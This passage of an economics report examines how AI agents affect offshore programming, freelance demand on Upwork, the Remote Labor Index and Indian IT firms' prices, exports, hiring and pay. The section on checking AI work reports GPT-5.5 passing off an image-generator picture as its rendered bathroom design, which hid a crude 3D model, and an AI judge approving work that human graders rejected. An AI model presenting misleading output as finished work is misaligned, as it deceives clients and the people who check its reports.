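Offshore workers can also become closer substitutes while offshore hiring falls. Suppose a firm recruits 100 junior programmers a year, 60 at home and 40 in India. AI cuts the total to 60, and because it also makes Indian recruits easier to work with, the firm hires half the new recruits in India. Hiring falls from 60 to 30 at home and from 40 to 30 in India. India's share rises from 40% to 50%, as Baldwin would predict, but a graduate in Hyderabad has a harder time finding a job. Raymond and Dillon's estimates don't suggest that home hiring fell faster than Indian hiring, but their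 margin of error is too wide to rule that out.

Contract reviews happen about once a year, so economists could use the same method to study the coding agents that firms began buying in late 2025. But to detect a one-third shift towards India among adopters, they would need to cut the standard error to about a sixth of its present size. That would take over 30 times as many firms hiring in India if reviews again led only a fifth of them to adopt. Records of what firms pay for the same job in each country would probably be more useful, since economists could also use them to measure wage pressure.

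## Whether AI is replacing the remote freelancer

A client who cares more about price may still hire a person, but the larger threat to freelancers is that the client will give the job to an AI agent instead. Tests on real projects show how often an agent could do the job, and platform records and company accounts show whether clients have started to buy less freelance work.

### The Remote Labor Index

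The most realistic of these tests is the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a set of 240 freelance projects that professionals priced at a total of $143,991. The team came from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, which sells training data to AI developers. They bought most of the projects from experienced Upwork freelancers, who had already done the work for clients.

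Each project includes a brief, the files needed for the job, and the professional's finished work. One brief is for an interactive map of happiness scores by country, and another is for three bathroom designs and six furniture layouts for a flat. The median project cost $200 and took 11.5 hours, though a few very large ones raise the average cost to $633.

The agent gets the brief and the files and submits its work without being allowed to ask questions. Human graders compare it with the professional's work and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the percentage of projects that pass.

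The best rate was 2.5% at launch in October 2025. By July 2026 it was 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November it reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for the company's newest model.

| Date | Best agent | Automation rate | Projects passed | Best from another developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
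| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 | Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2.1% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 | GPT-5.5, 6.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 | GPT-6 Astra, 20.8% |

Some of the rise up to July came from giving the agents more resources. At launch, an attempt cost $2.34 on average, and some agents had only an hour. By July, they had up to 24 hours, a much larger budget, over 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised each draft until it approved one or the budget ran out. Extra resources are a less likely explanation for the jump since then, because Fable 5.1, released about ten weeks before Fable 5.2, scored only 17.9%.

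The index is a poor measure of programming. It includes web development, games and data analysis, but its largest categories include video, computer-aided design (CAD) and graphic design. Mazeika and colleagues left out mobile apps, desktop software and software testing, mostly because graders could not judge the results in a web browser or because the work depends on a client's live systems. They also left out jobs that require talking to the client, which is a large part of what a good freelancer does. Agents are probably better at coding than at the average project in the index. Even when the index launched, coding interactive charts was one of the few things they did well, while many of their failures occurred because they could not see that a drawing or an animation looked wrong.

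### How much cheaper the projects have become

Mazeika and colleagues also measure how far agents reduce the cost of the whole set of projects, which they call autoflation:

autoflation = 1 − (sum of the cheapest successful method for each project) / (sum of the professionals' prices)

If no agent completes a project, the professional's price counts as the lowest cost. Suppose three projects cost $100, $200 and $700, and an agent completes only the $200 one, for $10. The set now costs $810 instead of $1,000, so autoflation is 19%, although the automation rate is 33%. The gap between the two measures was large at launch. The projects Manus completed were worth $1,720, so even if it had been free, it would have cut the cost of the set by only 1.2%.

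Autoflation overstates what a client would save, because it leaves out failed attempts and the time spent checking the agent's work. Suppose the client in the example tries the agent on all three projects, at $10 per attempt and $20 per check. That costs $90, and the client still has to pay professionals $800 to do the two projects the agent fails. The saving is 11% instead of 19%.

### When an agent is worth trying on a freelance project

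Trying an AI agent before hiring a person saves money on average if the agent's success rate exceeds the cost of an attempt divided by the cost of hiring the person. In July, the Center for AI Safety let most models spend up to $50 on a project and Fable 5 up to $150, because Fable 5 costs more to run. Graders at launch took an average of 11.4 minutes to check the work, but they could compare it with a professional's version, which a client would not have. Fifteen minutes of checking by someone who costs $80 an hour would add $20 to the cost of an attempt.

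| Price of the professional's work | Budget for the agent | Cost of an attempt with checking | Break-even success rate | Best automation rate at that budget, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $50 | $70 | 35% | 8.3% |
| $200 | $150 | $170 | 85% | 15.8% |
| $600 | $50 | $70 | 12% | 8.3% |
| $600 | $150 | $170 | 28% | 15.8% |

In July, a client who spent the full budget would have lost money in all four cases. But the budgets were ceilings, and many attempts presumably cost less. If Fable 5's attempts cost half its ceiling on average, the client would just about have broken even on the $600 project.

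At Fable 5.2's rate of 41.3%, trying the agent first now saves about $78, or 13%, on a $600 project if an attempt still costs up to $150, but it still loses money on a $200 project. At $50 an attempt, it saves money on both. Anthropic's product page does not give the budget per project, so the true saving could be larger or smaller.

The two prices can also represent the same project in two countries, because Indian freelancers earn about a third of what American freelancers do. With a $50 budget, an agent must succeed 12% of the time to be worth trying before hiring the American, and 35% of the time before hiring the Indian. The 41.3% success rate is already above both thresholds.

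An average success rate can also be misleading, because clients know what kind of job they need done. An agent that succeeds on 80% of logo jobs and 3% of floor plan jobs is well worth using for logos, whatever its average.

### Checking the work and the falling price of AI

Cheaper AI reduces the cost of an attempt, but someone still has to check the result. The Center for AI Safety tried to automate the checking with an AI judge that opened both versions of a project and decided whether a client would accept the agent's. After being tuned on older models, the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while human graders had passed 6.25%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the judge passed 18.8% and human graders 8.3%. Human graders had therefore rejected at least 65% of the GPT-5.5 projects that the judge approved.

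For one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom. It had made the picture with an image generator instead of rendering it from its 3D model, which was crude and misshapen. A client who looked only at the picture would have paid for the work, and a builder might have been the first to notice the problem. Checking such work properly requires someone who can use the design software, and who may charge more than $80 an hour.

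In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost for AI to reach a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a $150 attempt would cost about $11.50 a year later. With $20 of checking, the break-even success rate for a $200 project would drop from 85% to 16%, so an agent no better than Fable 5 would roughly break even. Further price cuts would matter little, because checking alone would keep the threshold at 10% even if the agent were free.

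The price of using the best model has not fallen nearly as fast, because newer models tend to do more work on each task. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, found that Fable 5.1 cost 20% more per task than Fable 5, despite a 75% cut in one of its token prices. Fable 5.2 is cheaper per token than Fable 5.1, but it averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task in the company's tests, as O’Shei reports in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (2026). A client can therefore get last year's quality for very little, but using the best current model adds noticeably to the cost of a $200 job.

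### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Epoch AI has also tried to automate its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tests built from tasks the group does regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Staff grade the results by hand, to the standard they expect of each other. In October the leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned an average of 65% of the available marks.

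*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports on six models tested by November. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, but no model met the employee standard on any task. Two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor when analysing a data centre. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is another reason to keep humans in charge of checking.

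An AI can score 82% with no passes. A report with four good sections and one badly wrong one might get 80%, but someone would have to find and fix the bad section before it could be published. Freelancers may therefore get shorter jobs rather than none. A client who would once have bought 20 hours of work may now buy five, from someone who can tell which parts of the AI's draft to keep.

### Fewer jobs

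AI agents could finish very few freelance projects before 2026, but chatbots had been doing smaller pieces of work since late 2022. Clients can respond to chatbots by hiring freelancers for fewer jobs, paying less for the same job, or hiring for different kinds of work. In technical freelancing, researchers have measured the number of jobs and the mix of work, but they have hardly studied what clients pay for the same job.

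The best-known early result comes from Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), who studied freelancers' job histories on Upwork and summarise their findings in Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*. After new AI tools were released in 2022, freelancers in more exposed occupations won about 2% fewer contracts than others and earned about 5% less. They must therefore have earned about 3% less per contract, because either rates fell or jobs got smaller. The occupations exposed to ChatGPT included proofreading and copy-editing, not programming, so this is not evidence about programmers.

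An early study by Demirci, Hannane and Zhu followed 1.4 million job posts on a large platform from July 2021 to July 2023. The Decoder reports that posts for work that AI could easily automate fell by 21% after ChatGPT's release, relative to posts for work with a large manual component. In *Harvard Business Review*, the three economists put the fall at about 30% for writing, 21% for software, website and app development, and 10% for engineering. The comparison group is a weakness because demand for software was falling in 2022 and 2023 for other reasons, including higher interest rates, and these may have affected jobs with a large manual component much less.

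More recent counts also show falls, though without a comparison group. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) reports that Vollna, a company that tracks Upwork, examined more than 2.2 million posts from 2025 and found declines in 11 of the site's 12 main categories. Translation fell by 20%, and IT and networking, which covers databases, security and system administration, fell by 27%. Counts of posts miss work that clients give directly to freelancers they already know. Siddiq and Zhang's Upwork data, which count contracts, show a smaller fall of about 7% in the categories most exposed to AI, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026). But their exposure scores rate software developers as barely affected, so the figure mostly reflects other occupations.

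### Where the clients' money went

*Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) compares what firms pay freelance platforms such as Upwork and Fiverr with what they pay OpenAI and Anthropic. A fall in job posts does not by itself show that clients spent the money on AI instead. The data come from Stevens's employer, Ramp, an American company that manages other firms' expenses. The platforms' share of these firms' spending fell from 0.66% in late 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025, while the two AI companies' share rose from zero to 2.85%. More than half of the firms that used a platform in the second quarter of 2022 spent nothing on these platforms three years later.

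Stevens then sorted the firms by how much of their spending had gone to platforms before ChatGPT. By the third quarter of 2025, the platforms' share had fallen by 15 percentage points more at the most dependent firms than at the least dependent ones, while the AI companies' share had risen by 0.8 points more. Stevens estimates that for every dollar cut from freelancing, the most dependent firms spent an extra three cents on AI and moderately dependent firms spent an extra 30 cents.

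The study probably overstates how much of the fall AI caused. It includes only firms that bought from platforms in both the first and second quarters of 2022. Many of them must have been in the middle of a project that later ended, and the study leaves out firms that started using platforms afterward. The most dependent firms had also spent even more in late 2021, which suggests that their spending was already falling. To separate this from the effect of AI, Stevens would need to know how many buyers stopped over a similar three-year period before ChatGPT.

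Upwork's totals suggest that ordinary turnover explains much of the 79% drop in the platforms' share of spending at Stevens's firms. Customers spent about $4.1 billion through the site in 2022, according to its annual report for that year, and $4.0 billion in 2025, a fall of roughly 11% after inflation.

The three cents also leave out the labour of whoever now uses the AI. Suppose a marketing manager uses an AI tool to make a small website change instead of paying a freelancer $200. The AI costs $6, but if the job takes an hour of the manager's time, which costs the firm $70, the total is $76. The firm still has a good reason to switch, but it saves 62% rather than 97%.

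Spending has stayed nearly flat while posts have fallen, so the average job must have grown. Huxiu reports that Upwork's managers told investors in early 2026 that AI was hurting contracts worth $500 or less. This seems to conflict with the break-even rule, which makes agents most attractive on expensive projects, especially as the Center for AI Safety found that agents succeeded no less often on projects that took professionals longer. The explanation is probably that clients use AI to do small jobs themselves. A manager who already pays for ChatGPT can try a $50 job at no extra cost and see within minutes whether the result is good enough. Handing a $5,000 project to an agent requires a budget, a specification and a qualified person to check the work, so it may save more money but happen later.

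### Web development before and after AI improved

Using difference-in-differences, Qiao, Rui and Xiong (2026) estimated that ChatGPT's release reduced freelance translators' work and earnings but increased those of freelance web developers. They explain this with a model in which each occupation has an inflection point. Before that point, AI helps freelancers work faster, so they can offer more for the same money and win more business. After it, AI is good enough for clients to use without a freelancer, and each further improvement leaves freelancers with fewer jobs. On this account, translation had passed its inflection point by late 2022, but web development had not.

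Their result for web developers conflicts with the 21% fall in software job posts that Demirci, Hannane and Zhu found. Their study follows the work and earnings of individual freelancers, whereas Demirci, Hannane and Zhu counted the jobs clients advertised. Freelancers who stayed active could have gained while posts fell if others left or existing clients gave them more work.

American web developers gained more from ChatGPT than those in other countries, which counts against the view that AI mainly helps offshore workers catch up. In contrast, Cao and Li found that non-native English speakers on Upwork caught up slightly with native speakers. Both effects could be real, because Cao and Li's result is for freelancers in general, not just web developers.

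Web development may since have passed its own inflection point. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) compares Upwork posts in the first half of 2026 with those a year earlier and finds that web development's share of posts fell more than any other category's.

| Technical category on Upwork | Change in share of all posts, first half of 2025 to first half of 2026 (percentage points) |
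|---|---|
| Mobile development | +2.27 |
| Software testing | +0.58 |
| Civil and structural engineering | +0.08 |
| Mechanical engineering; electrical engineering; 3D modelling and CAD | +0.04 each |
| Network and system administration | −0.14 |
| Data analysis; data extraction | −0.29 each |
| Scripts and utilities | −0.35 |
| Web and mobile design | −0.68 |
| Web development | −1.98 |

These are shares of all Upwork posts, which Huxiu reports fell 19.1% in the first half of 2026. If that is a comparison with a year earlier, mobile development posts rose about 14%, while software testing posts fell about 13% despite their larger share. Engineering design held its share, so its posts fell roughly in line with the total.

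The decline in web development matters especially for offshore workers. On the platform that Brinatti and colleagues studied, Indian freelancers did about half of the jobs in software and web development. But none of the studies of demand reports which countries' freelancers lost the work.

### The OpenAI and Upwork study

Chin and colleagues also tested whether people are replacing freelancers with ChatGPT. They sorted about 36,000 ChatGPT conversations into Upwork's categories of work. For each of 63 categories, they divided its share of ChatGPT use in late 2025 by its share of Upwork posts in early 2023. A high ratio means the work makes up a much larger share of ChatGPT use than it did of Upwork posts.

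If ChatGPT replaces freelancers, categories with high ratios should lose share on Upwork and those with low ratios should gain it. That happened in 43 of the 63 categories. Six others gained share despite heavy ChatGPT use, and the remaining 14 lost share despite light use. If ChatGPT use and freelance demand were unrelated, about half of the categories would fit the pattern, so 43 is fairly good evidence of some replacement. The clearest case is content writing, where posts fell more than twice as fast as posts overall.

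The test is weaker for programming because someone who builds a website with AI is likely to use a dedicated tool such as Claude Code, which a count of ChatGPT conversations would miss. Web development made up under 0.5% of the conversations, but that can't be a good measure of how much web development people do with AI.

Three of the report's authors work for OpenAI and three for Upwork. Both companies benefit from the conclusion that AI changes freelance work and creates demand for new kinds of it, and the report emphasises the larger budgets of AI-related projects. But its figures on writing and web development are easier to believe because they are not good publicity for a freelance platform.

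### Rates, budgets and hours

Chin and colleagues call a job post AI-related if it asks for AI skills, requires AI tools or involves improving something an AI produced. Fixed-price AI-related projects had budgets about 52% higher than other projects posted in the same category and month. For a typical $500 project, that would mean a budget of $760.

Most of the difference seems to come from extra work. Among jobs that pay by the hour, AI-related posts offered only 1.5% more an hour than comparable ones, but freelancers worked 41% more hours in the first 90 days. Upwork's *AI Trends on the World's Work Marketplace* advertises a much larger hourly premium of more than 40%. That figure compares everyone who does AI-related work with everyone who doesn't, so it presumably includes the difference in pay between machine-learning engineers and data-entry clerks. Even the 52% may partly reflect who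 is hiring, because companies with AI projects are probably larger than the average client and have more to spend.

New AI work is also paying less per contract. Huxiu reports that in early 2026 Upwork had 90% more contracts for generative AI and creative production than a year earlier, but earnings per contract were 13% lower. Total earnings from these contracts still rose by about 65%. The figures don't show whether earnings per contract fell because of lower rates or smaller jobs.

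None of this shows whether AI has lowered the price of the same piece of technical work. A client who paid $300 for an online shop in 2022 may pay $200 for an identical one today, or may pay $300 for a much better one. We can't distinguish these cases using average rates, which also rise if the cheapest jobs disappear. Brinatti and colleagues compared successive jobs by the same freelancer, which would come closer to measuring the change, but their data end in 2020. Until someone repeats that comparison with newer data, the evidence on lower rates for programmers consists mainly of small shifts towards cheaper freelancers and interviews such as Hasan's.

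### Freelancers who change fields

Freelancers who lose work to AI can move into other kinds of work. Yiu, Seamans, Raj and Liu (2026) studied this on an online platform after generative AI arrived. According to Chin and colleagues' summary, the more exposed freelancers moved away from their old fields and bid for more valuable contracts, though skills useful in only one field held some of them back. (Liu works for Upwork and also co-wrote the report with OpenAI.) Stevens cites other research in which ChatGPT helped freelancers move into programming.

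Translators and copywriters who move into freelance programming can put pressure on programmers' pay even when demand for programming holds up. Suppose 500 freelance programmers share 1,000 jobs a month, two each. If 100 former translators and copywriters join them and the number of jobs stays the same, the average falls to about 1.7 jobs, or 17% fewer. A study that compared occupations exposed to AI with programming would then understate the damage to those occupations, because programmers are worse off too. The doubling of applications per coding job on Freelancer.com is consistent with this, although one-click applications explain some of the increase.

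More onshore workers may also be turning to freelancing. Upwork (2026) reports that the share of skilled American office workers who freelance rose from 28% to 38% in a year, based on a survey of 2,400 people. Such a large rise in one year is hard to believe, and the company benefits from making freelancing look popular. If the figure is even partly right, freelancers in Lahore and Manila face more competition from Americans while clients post fewer jobs.

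People who change fields also start without a track record in the new one, and beginners' work is disappearing fastest. Huxiu reports that entry-level jobs fell from nearly 15% of Upwork posts in 2024 to under 9% in 2025, and that their number dropped by a further 29.3% in the first half of 2026. Clients ask for an expert in nearly half of the new AI-related projects in IT and networking. A translator in Manila who learns to build websites with an AI assistant may be capable of a $100 job, but there are fewer such jobs to start with.

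## What AI is doing to prices, exports and jobs in Indian IT services

Upwork's customers spend about $4 billion a year. India's software services exports are more than fifty times as large, and most of the buyers are in America and Europe. Indian contracts, exports and payrolls should show whether AI is expanding offshoring, replacing it or leaving it much the same.

Large Indian IT firms built their business on a staffing pyramid, with a few architects and project managers at the top and many young programmers below. According to Huxiu, the firms recruit graduates every year, start them on testing, maintenance and basic coding, and promote them from there. The new graduates keep average pay low. Clients traditionally paid by the hour, so a project that needed more people brought in more money.

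In a hypothetical team of ten juniors and one senior engineer, each junior costs the firm $14 an hour, including overheads, and the client pays $20. The senior engineer costs $35 an hour and bills at $45. The client pays $245 an hour in total, and the firm makes a profit of $70, of which $60 comes from the juniors. If AI agents let the senior engineer and four juniors produce the same software in the same time, the client's bill and the firm's profit both fall by about half, to $125 and $34 an hour, even though each person produces more than twice as much.

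### Price cuts and payment by results

Clients have noticed that the work takes fewer hours. They now want to pay less for it, according to *AI reshapes India’s IT services sector contracts* (Ishwarbharath B, Abhirami G and Suresh, 2026), a Reuters report from August. Sandeep Kalra, who runs the mid-sized firm Persistent Systems, said the firm's clients wanted the same work faster and for 25% to 30% less. Other executives said that some customers now use AI to do the work themselves and that contracts are getting shorter.

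Suppliers increasingly charge for results instead of hours. K Krithivasan of Tata Consultancy Services (TCS) told Reuters that about 80% of the company's contracts for finance, human resources and other business services now depend on measures of performance. An unnamed source said the share had doubled since late 2023. Cognizant agreed with Daimler Truck in February to split whatever AI saves. HCLTech gets nothing from the German utility E.ON for the first year of a cloud-management contract, and its later payments depend on efficiency gains and business results. (The terms of both deals come from people familiar with them, not from the companies.)

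Payment by results changes who gains when AI saves time. Suppose a job takes 1,000 hours, and each hour costs the supplier $20 and the client $30, so the supplier's profit is $10,000. AI then cuts the job to 700 hours. Under hourly billing, the profit falls to $7,000. Under a fixed fee of $30,000, it rises to $16,000, so the client asks for a discount. A discount of 25% reduces the profit to $8,500. But if AI only cuts the job to 900 hours, the supplier makes $4,500 at the discounted fee, less than half the original profit.

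Some Indian IT suppliers are now basing their prices on how much they expect AI to improve. Mohit Joshi, who runs Tech Mahindra, told analysts that some rivals were guaranteeing prices on the assumption that productivity would rise by 70–80% within five to seven years, even though chips are getting more expensive. He called some competitors irrational, and Infosys said it had walked away from contracts that no longer made economic sense. Gains on this scale are still plausible, since Cognizant says it used AI to rebuild a logistics company's transport software for 37% less than the conventional approach would have cost, according to Webindia123's *AI may deepen pricing pressure on Indian IT services* (2026).

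Analysts at the Japanese broker Nomura estimate that AI-led price cuts will reduce the industry's revenue by 3–4% in the year to March 2027, according to Webindia123's *AI-led price deflation to drag Indian IT revenue by 3-4% in FY27* (2026). They put clients' savings at 25–40%, compared with typical renewal discounts of 15–25% before AI. Revenue can fall by much less than these savings because clients were already getting a discount and only some contracts come up for renewal each year. At the midpoints of these ranges, AI has added 12.5 percentage points to the usual discount. If a quarter to a third of revenue came up for renewal in a year, that would reduce total revenue by roughly 3–4%.

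Brokers disagree about how long this will last. Nomura thinks the drag could start to ease within two or three quarters, because much of the business has already been through one round of cuts. Systematix expects that better models may first intensify the pressure and cause a second round. CLSA forecasts that new AI work could outweigh the price cuts by the year to March 2030, according to Webindia123's *AI volumes may outweigh revenue deflation for IT sector by FY30* (2026). CLSA also found no evidence so far of a major contraction in large deals or in big companies' IT budgets.

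### Exports are still growing

Indian software exporters sold $221.4 billion of services abroad in the financial year that ended in March 2026, 8.2% more than the year before, according to the Reserve Bank of India's annual survey, reported in Business Standard's *India's software services exports rise 8.2% to $221.4 bn in FY26* (2026). IT services grew by 12% to $147 billion and engineering services by 11% to $12 billion. Business process outsourcing grew by less than half a percent, to $56 billion.

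Total exports, which include sales by Indian companies' foreign subsidiaries, also grew faster. They rose 9.5%, compared with 6.5% the year before, according to the Reserve Bank of India's release for 2024/25.

The standstill in spending on business process outsourcing is what one would expect if AI replaces offshored work first, since data entry and customer support are easy to specify and check. But the amount of work can grow while spending stays flat if prices are falling. If prices fell by 10%, clients got 11% more work for the same $56 billion.

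Other figures fit the view that AI expands offshoring. American buyers accounted for about two-thirds of the increase in exports, and the share of work exporters did away from the client's premises rose from 90.7% to 91.7%. Neither change shows that AI was the cause, since tougher American visa rules also encourage clients to have work done in India.

ING, a Dutch bank, sees "adaptation, not decline", according to Business Standard's *India's outsourcing industry holds ground as AI reshapes jobs, says ING* (2026). Its economist Deepali Bhargava argues that clients are moving from repetitive tasks to analytics, software development and engineering design. Software exports have risen from 3.3% of India's national income before the pandemic to 5.2%. That rise slightly overstates the industry's growth, because exporters bill mostly in dollars and the rupee has been falling. ING's comparison with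 other countries is more persuasive. India's exports of all digitally deliverable services have grown by 45% since 2022, against 32% worldwide, so India's share of the world total rose during the years in which language models became able to write code.

The growth seems to have continued into 2026. Exports of all services, not just software, were 13.4% higher in July than a year earlier, according to Webindia123's *India's services exports rise 13.4% to USD 38.25 billion in July* (2026). Export totals are a poor guide to jobs, though, because they don't distinguish work a firm does with AI agents from work its programmers do by hand.

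### The shift to captive centres

The large IT firms have had little of this growth. On the central bank's balance-of-payments figures, which differ from its survey, software exports rose 12.8% in 2025/26 to $203.7 billion. Sales at the ten largest listed IT firms rose only 3.6%, to $93.3 billion, according to Business Standard's *India's software services exports boom leaves IT companies behind* (2026). Their sales were equal to 45.8% of exports, down from 71.9% in 2017/18. (Even 45.8% overstates their share, because it includes business done by their foreign subsidiaries. The firms' own foreign-currency revenue comes to 33% of exports.)

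AI can't have started this decline, which began more than four years before ChatGPT's release. The most likely explanation is that multinationals have been setting up captive centres instead of hiring Indian suppliers. Huxiu counts about 2,117 centres in 2025/26, with 2.36 million staff and $100 billion in revenue. If all of that revenue counted as software exports, it would be about half of the balance-of-payments total, but some centres do other kinds of work.

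A bank that moves a project from Infosys to its own office in Hyderabad has not reduced its offshoring. The large IT firms' weak sales are therefore poor evidence that AI is replacing offshored work. The growth of captive centres also suggests that the barriers to hiring abroad are not limiting large companies.

The threat that captive centres pose to the IT firms may be temporary. Nomura expects some companies to sell their centres to suppliers over the next one to two years to recover their investment.

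Smaller suppliers are also taking work from the largest ones. Ishwarbharath B and colleagues report that in April to June 2026, revenue rose 16% at Persistent and about a third at Coforge, both mid-sized firms, compared with 1–3% at TCS, Infosys, Wipro and HCLTech. Clients used to need a supplier that could put thousands of programmers on a project, but that capacity is less of an advantage now that AI does more of the work.

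### How much more work the firms need

Whether falling prices cost jobs depends on how much more clients buy and on how much more each worker produces:

revenue = price × volume

headcount = volume / output per worker

If prices fall by 20%, volume has to rise by 25% to keep revenue the same, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. If each worker also produces 25% more, the same number of people can do the extra work. The table shows what happens when these changes don't offset each other exactly.

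| Prices | Output per worker | Volume | Revenue | Headcount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −20% | +25% | +25% | unchanged | unchanged |
| −20% | +25% | unchanged | −20% | −20% |
| −20% | +50% | +25% | unchanged | −17% |
| −20% | +50% | +50% | +20% | unchanged |
| −20% | +10% | +25% | unchanged | +14% |

In the bottom row, the firm has promised its clients larger productivity gains than AI delivers, which is the danger in contracts that guarantee future gains. It needs 14% more people for the same revenue, so it has to accept a lower margin or pay each person less.

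The actual changes so far are much smaller. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, revenue excluding exchange-rate movements grew by 1.5% at Infosys and 2.6% at HCLTech, according to Dhruvaraj's *India’s IT firms hold margins as AI gains offset cost pressures* (2026). If AI lowered their prices by 3.5%, the middle of Nomura's range, the volume of work must have grown by about 5% at Infosys and 6% at HCLTech. Over the same year, staff numbers grew by 0.2% at Infosys (EconoTimes, *Infosys Adds 4,480 Employees as IT Services Attrition Falls to 12.7%*, 2026) and 1.6% at HCLTech (Free Press Journal, *HCLTech Adds 6,450 Employees In September Quarter*, 2026). Assuming the same fall in prices, output per worker rose by about 5% at both firms.

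This estimate is rough because Nomura's figure covers the whole industry and headcounts leave out subcontractors, but 5% a year is far below the gains that clients are asking suppliers to promise. So far, growing demand has roughly offset higher productivity, as the optimists expected, but it has created few new jobs at these firms.

Jobs would be harder to preserve if output per worker rose by 15% a year, because the volume of work would have to grow at the same rate. India's software exports have grown about that fast in dollar terms over the past five years, but the ten largest firms' sales have grown by only 7.4% a year.

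Much of the new demand is for AI work. HCLTech's quarterly revenue from what it calls advanced AI services rose 78% in a year to $219 million. That increase of about $96 million was roughly all of the company's growth, so revenue from its other business was nearly flat. TCS and Infosys each say AI accounts for about a tenth of their revenue, though each company decides what to count as AI.

### Layoffs and graduate recruits

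TCS is the only large Indian IT firm to have announced mass layoffs in the AI era. Reuters put the number at more than 12,000, while Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026) put it at nearly 20,000. Hiring also almost stopped in 2025/26, with the leading firms adding a net 17 people in nine months, according to ING figures cited by Huxiu.

Hiring has since recovered somewhat. The five largest firms added 16,055 people between April and September 2026, compared with 3,097 a year earlier, when the TCS layoffs lowered the total. The 2026 increase was still little more than 1% of their combined workforce. Wipro's headcount fell sharply in the third quarter. According to Huxiu, the company says its internal use of AI has freed capacity equal to 20,000 employees, many of whom it has retrained or moved to other work.

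V. Balakrishnan, a former chief financial officer of Infosys, told Reuters that "the pyramid model is gone" because coding agents can do the basic coding. Graduate recruitment at Indian IT firms does not yet support his claim. TCS offered jobs to 25,000 graduates for 2026/27, and about 24,000 had joined by September (Dhruvaraj, 2026, *TCS adds 4,458 employees in Q2, on boards 10,000 freshers*). Infosys plans to hire 20,000 this year. HCLTech expects to hire about 11,000, the same as last year. Wipro aims to match last year's 7,500 but had hired only 1,000 by October.

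Subtracting the graduates from the change in total staff shows what happened to everyone else.

| Firm | Staff at end of September 2026 | Change since March | Graduates who joined | Implied change in other staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCS | 598,056 | +13,537 | about 24,000 | about −10,500 |
| Infosys | 332,542 | about +4,500 | about 8,000 | about −3,500 |
| HCLTech | 230,339 | +3,158 | 7,192 | about −4,000 |

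In a staffing pyramid, some people always leave in mid-career and graduates take their places, so the last column is not a count of jobs lost to AI. But Neeti Sharma, who runs the recruitment firm TeamLease Digital, told Business Standard that firms are laying off more people than they replace, particularly those with five to 12 years' experience in software maintenance, manual testing and technical support. She attributes this to AI doing more of the routine work.

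These losses fit the view that AI replaces well-specified offshored work first. The pattern by age is the opposite of what Raymond and Dillon found at multinationals that adopted Copilot, where junior hiring fell and experienced hiring held up. Pay may explain some of the difference. Replacing an Indian graduate with an AI agent saves little because graduate pay is so low, whereas an engineer with ten years of manual testing experience costs several times as much. Many of these graduates may also be doing different work from earlier recruits, since firms now hire more of them for AI and other specialised roles.

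No comparable quarterly headcounts exist for captive centres, so it is hard to tell whether their hiring has sped up or slowed since firms began using coding agents. The Copilot study's estimate of multinationals' hiring in India is too imprecise to show which.

### Whether the price cuts have reached pay

A supplier can absorb a price cut by getting more work out of each employee, accepting a lower margin or holding down pay. Margins have not fallen so far. According to Dhruvaraj's figures, operating margins were unchanged between the second and third quarters of 2026 at TCS (24%) and Infosys (21%). They rose by 1.3 percentage points to 18.2% at HCLTech, by 0.5 points to 16.5% at Wipro and by 0.4 points to 14.8% at Tech Mahindra. The companies credit automation and tighter cost control.

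The weak rupee must have helped too. In 2025/26, the ten largest firms' sales rose 3.6% in dollars but 8.1% in rupees. Most of their employees earn rupees, so the weaker currency gave the firms several percentage points of extra revenue to cover Indian wages. Without that revenue, price cuts would have put more pressure on margins, pay or both.

Pay in Indian IT services fell by 1% over the past year, before adjusting for inflation, and was roughly flat over two years, according to data from the jobs platform foundit reported in IANS's *AI job salaries surge 23 pc since 2024* (2026). Pay for AI jobs rose by 12% in the past year. Entry-level workers earn ₹268,000 to ₹508,000 a year (about $3,000 to $5,800) in IT services, compared with ₹887,000 to ₹1.54 million in AI jobs.

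These figures compare types of job and don't follow individuals, so people who kept their jobs may have had raises. HCLTech started its annual pay increases on 1 October.

Graduate pay is split in the same way. HCLTech pays most campus recruits from ₹450,000 a year (about $5,000) and its "Elite Engineers" from ₹1.8 million (The New Indian Express, *HCLTech raises fresher pay for specialised skills as AI reshapes campus hiring*, 2026). The elite group makes up 15–20% of graduate hires (Kanchwala, *HCLTech Revises Fresher Salaries With Top Hires Starting At ₹18 Lakh*, 2026). At TCS, graduate pay ranges from ₹340,000 to ₹1.18 million (Makhana Mornings, *AI pay in India*, 2026). Some people with four years' experience in conventional IT services earn ₹500,000 to ₹800,000, less than half the starting salary of an elite recruit at HCLTech.

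Workers in conventional roles also seem to have fewer jobs to move to. The share of Infosys staff who left voluntarily fell from 14.3% to 12.7% in a year, which suggests that fewer had better offers, although they may simply have been happier. Captive centres should be adding to workers' options, because they compete for the same engineers. Foundit credits them, along with product companies and AI start-ups, for making Bengaluru the best-paying city for AI jobs, but this shows little about what they pay ordinary programmers.

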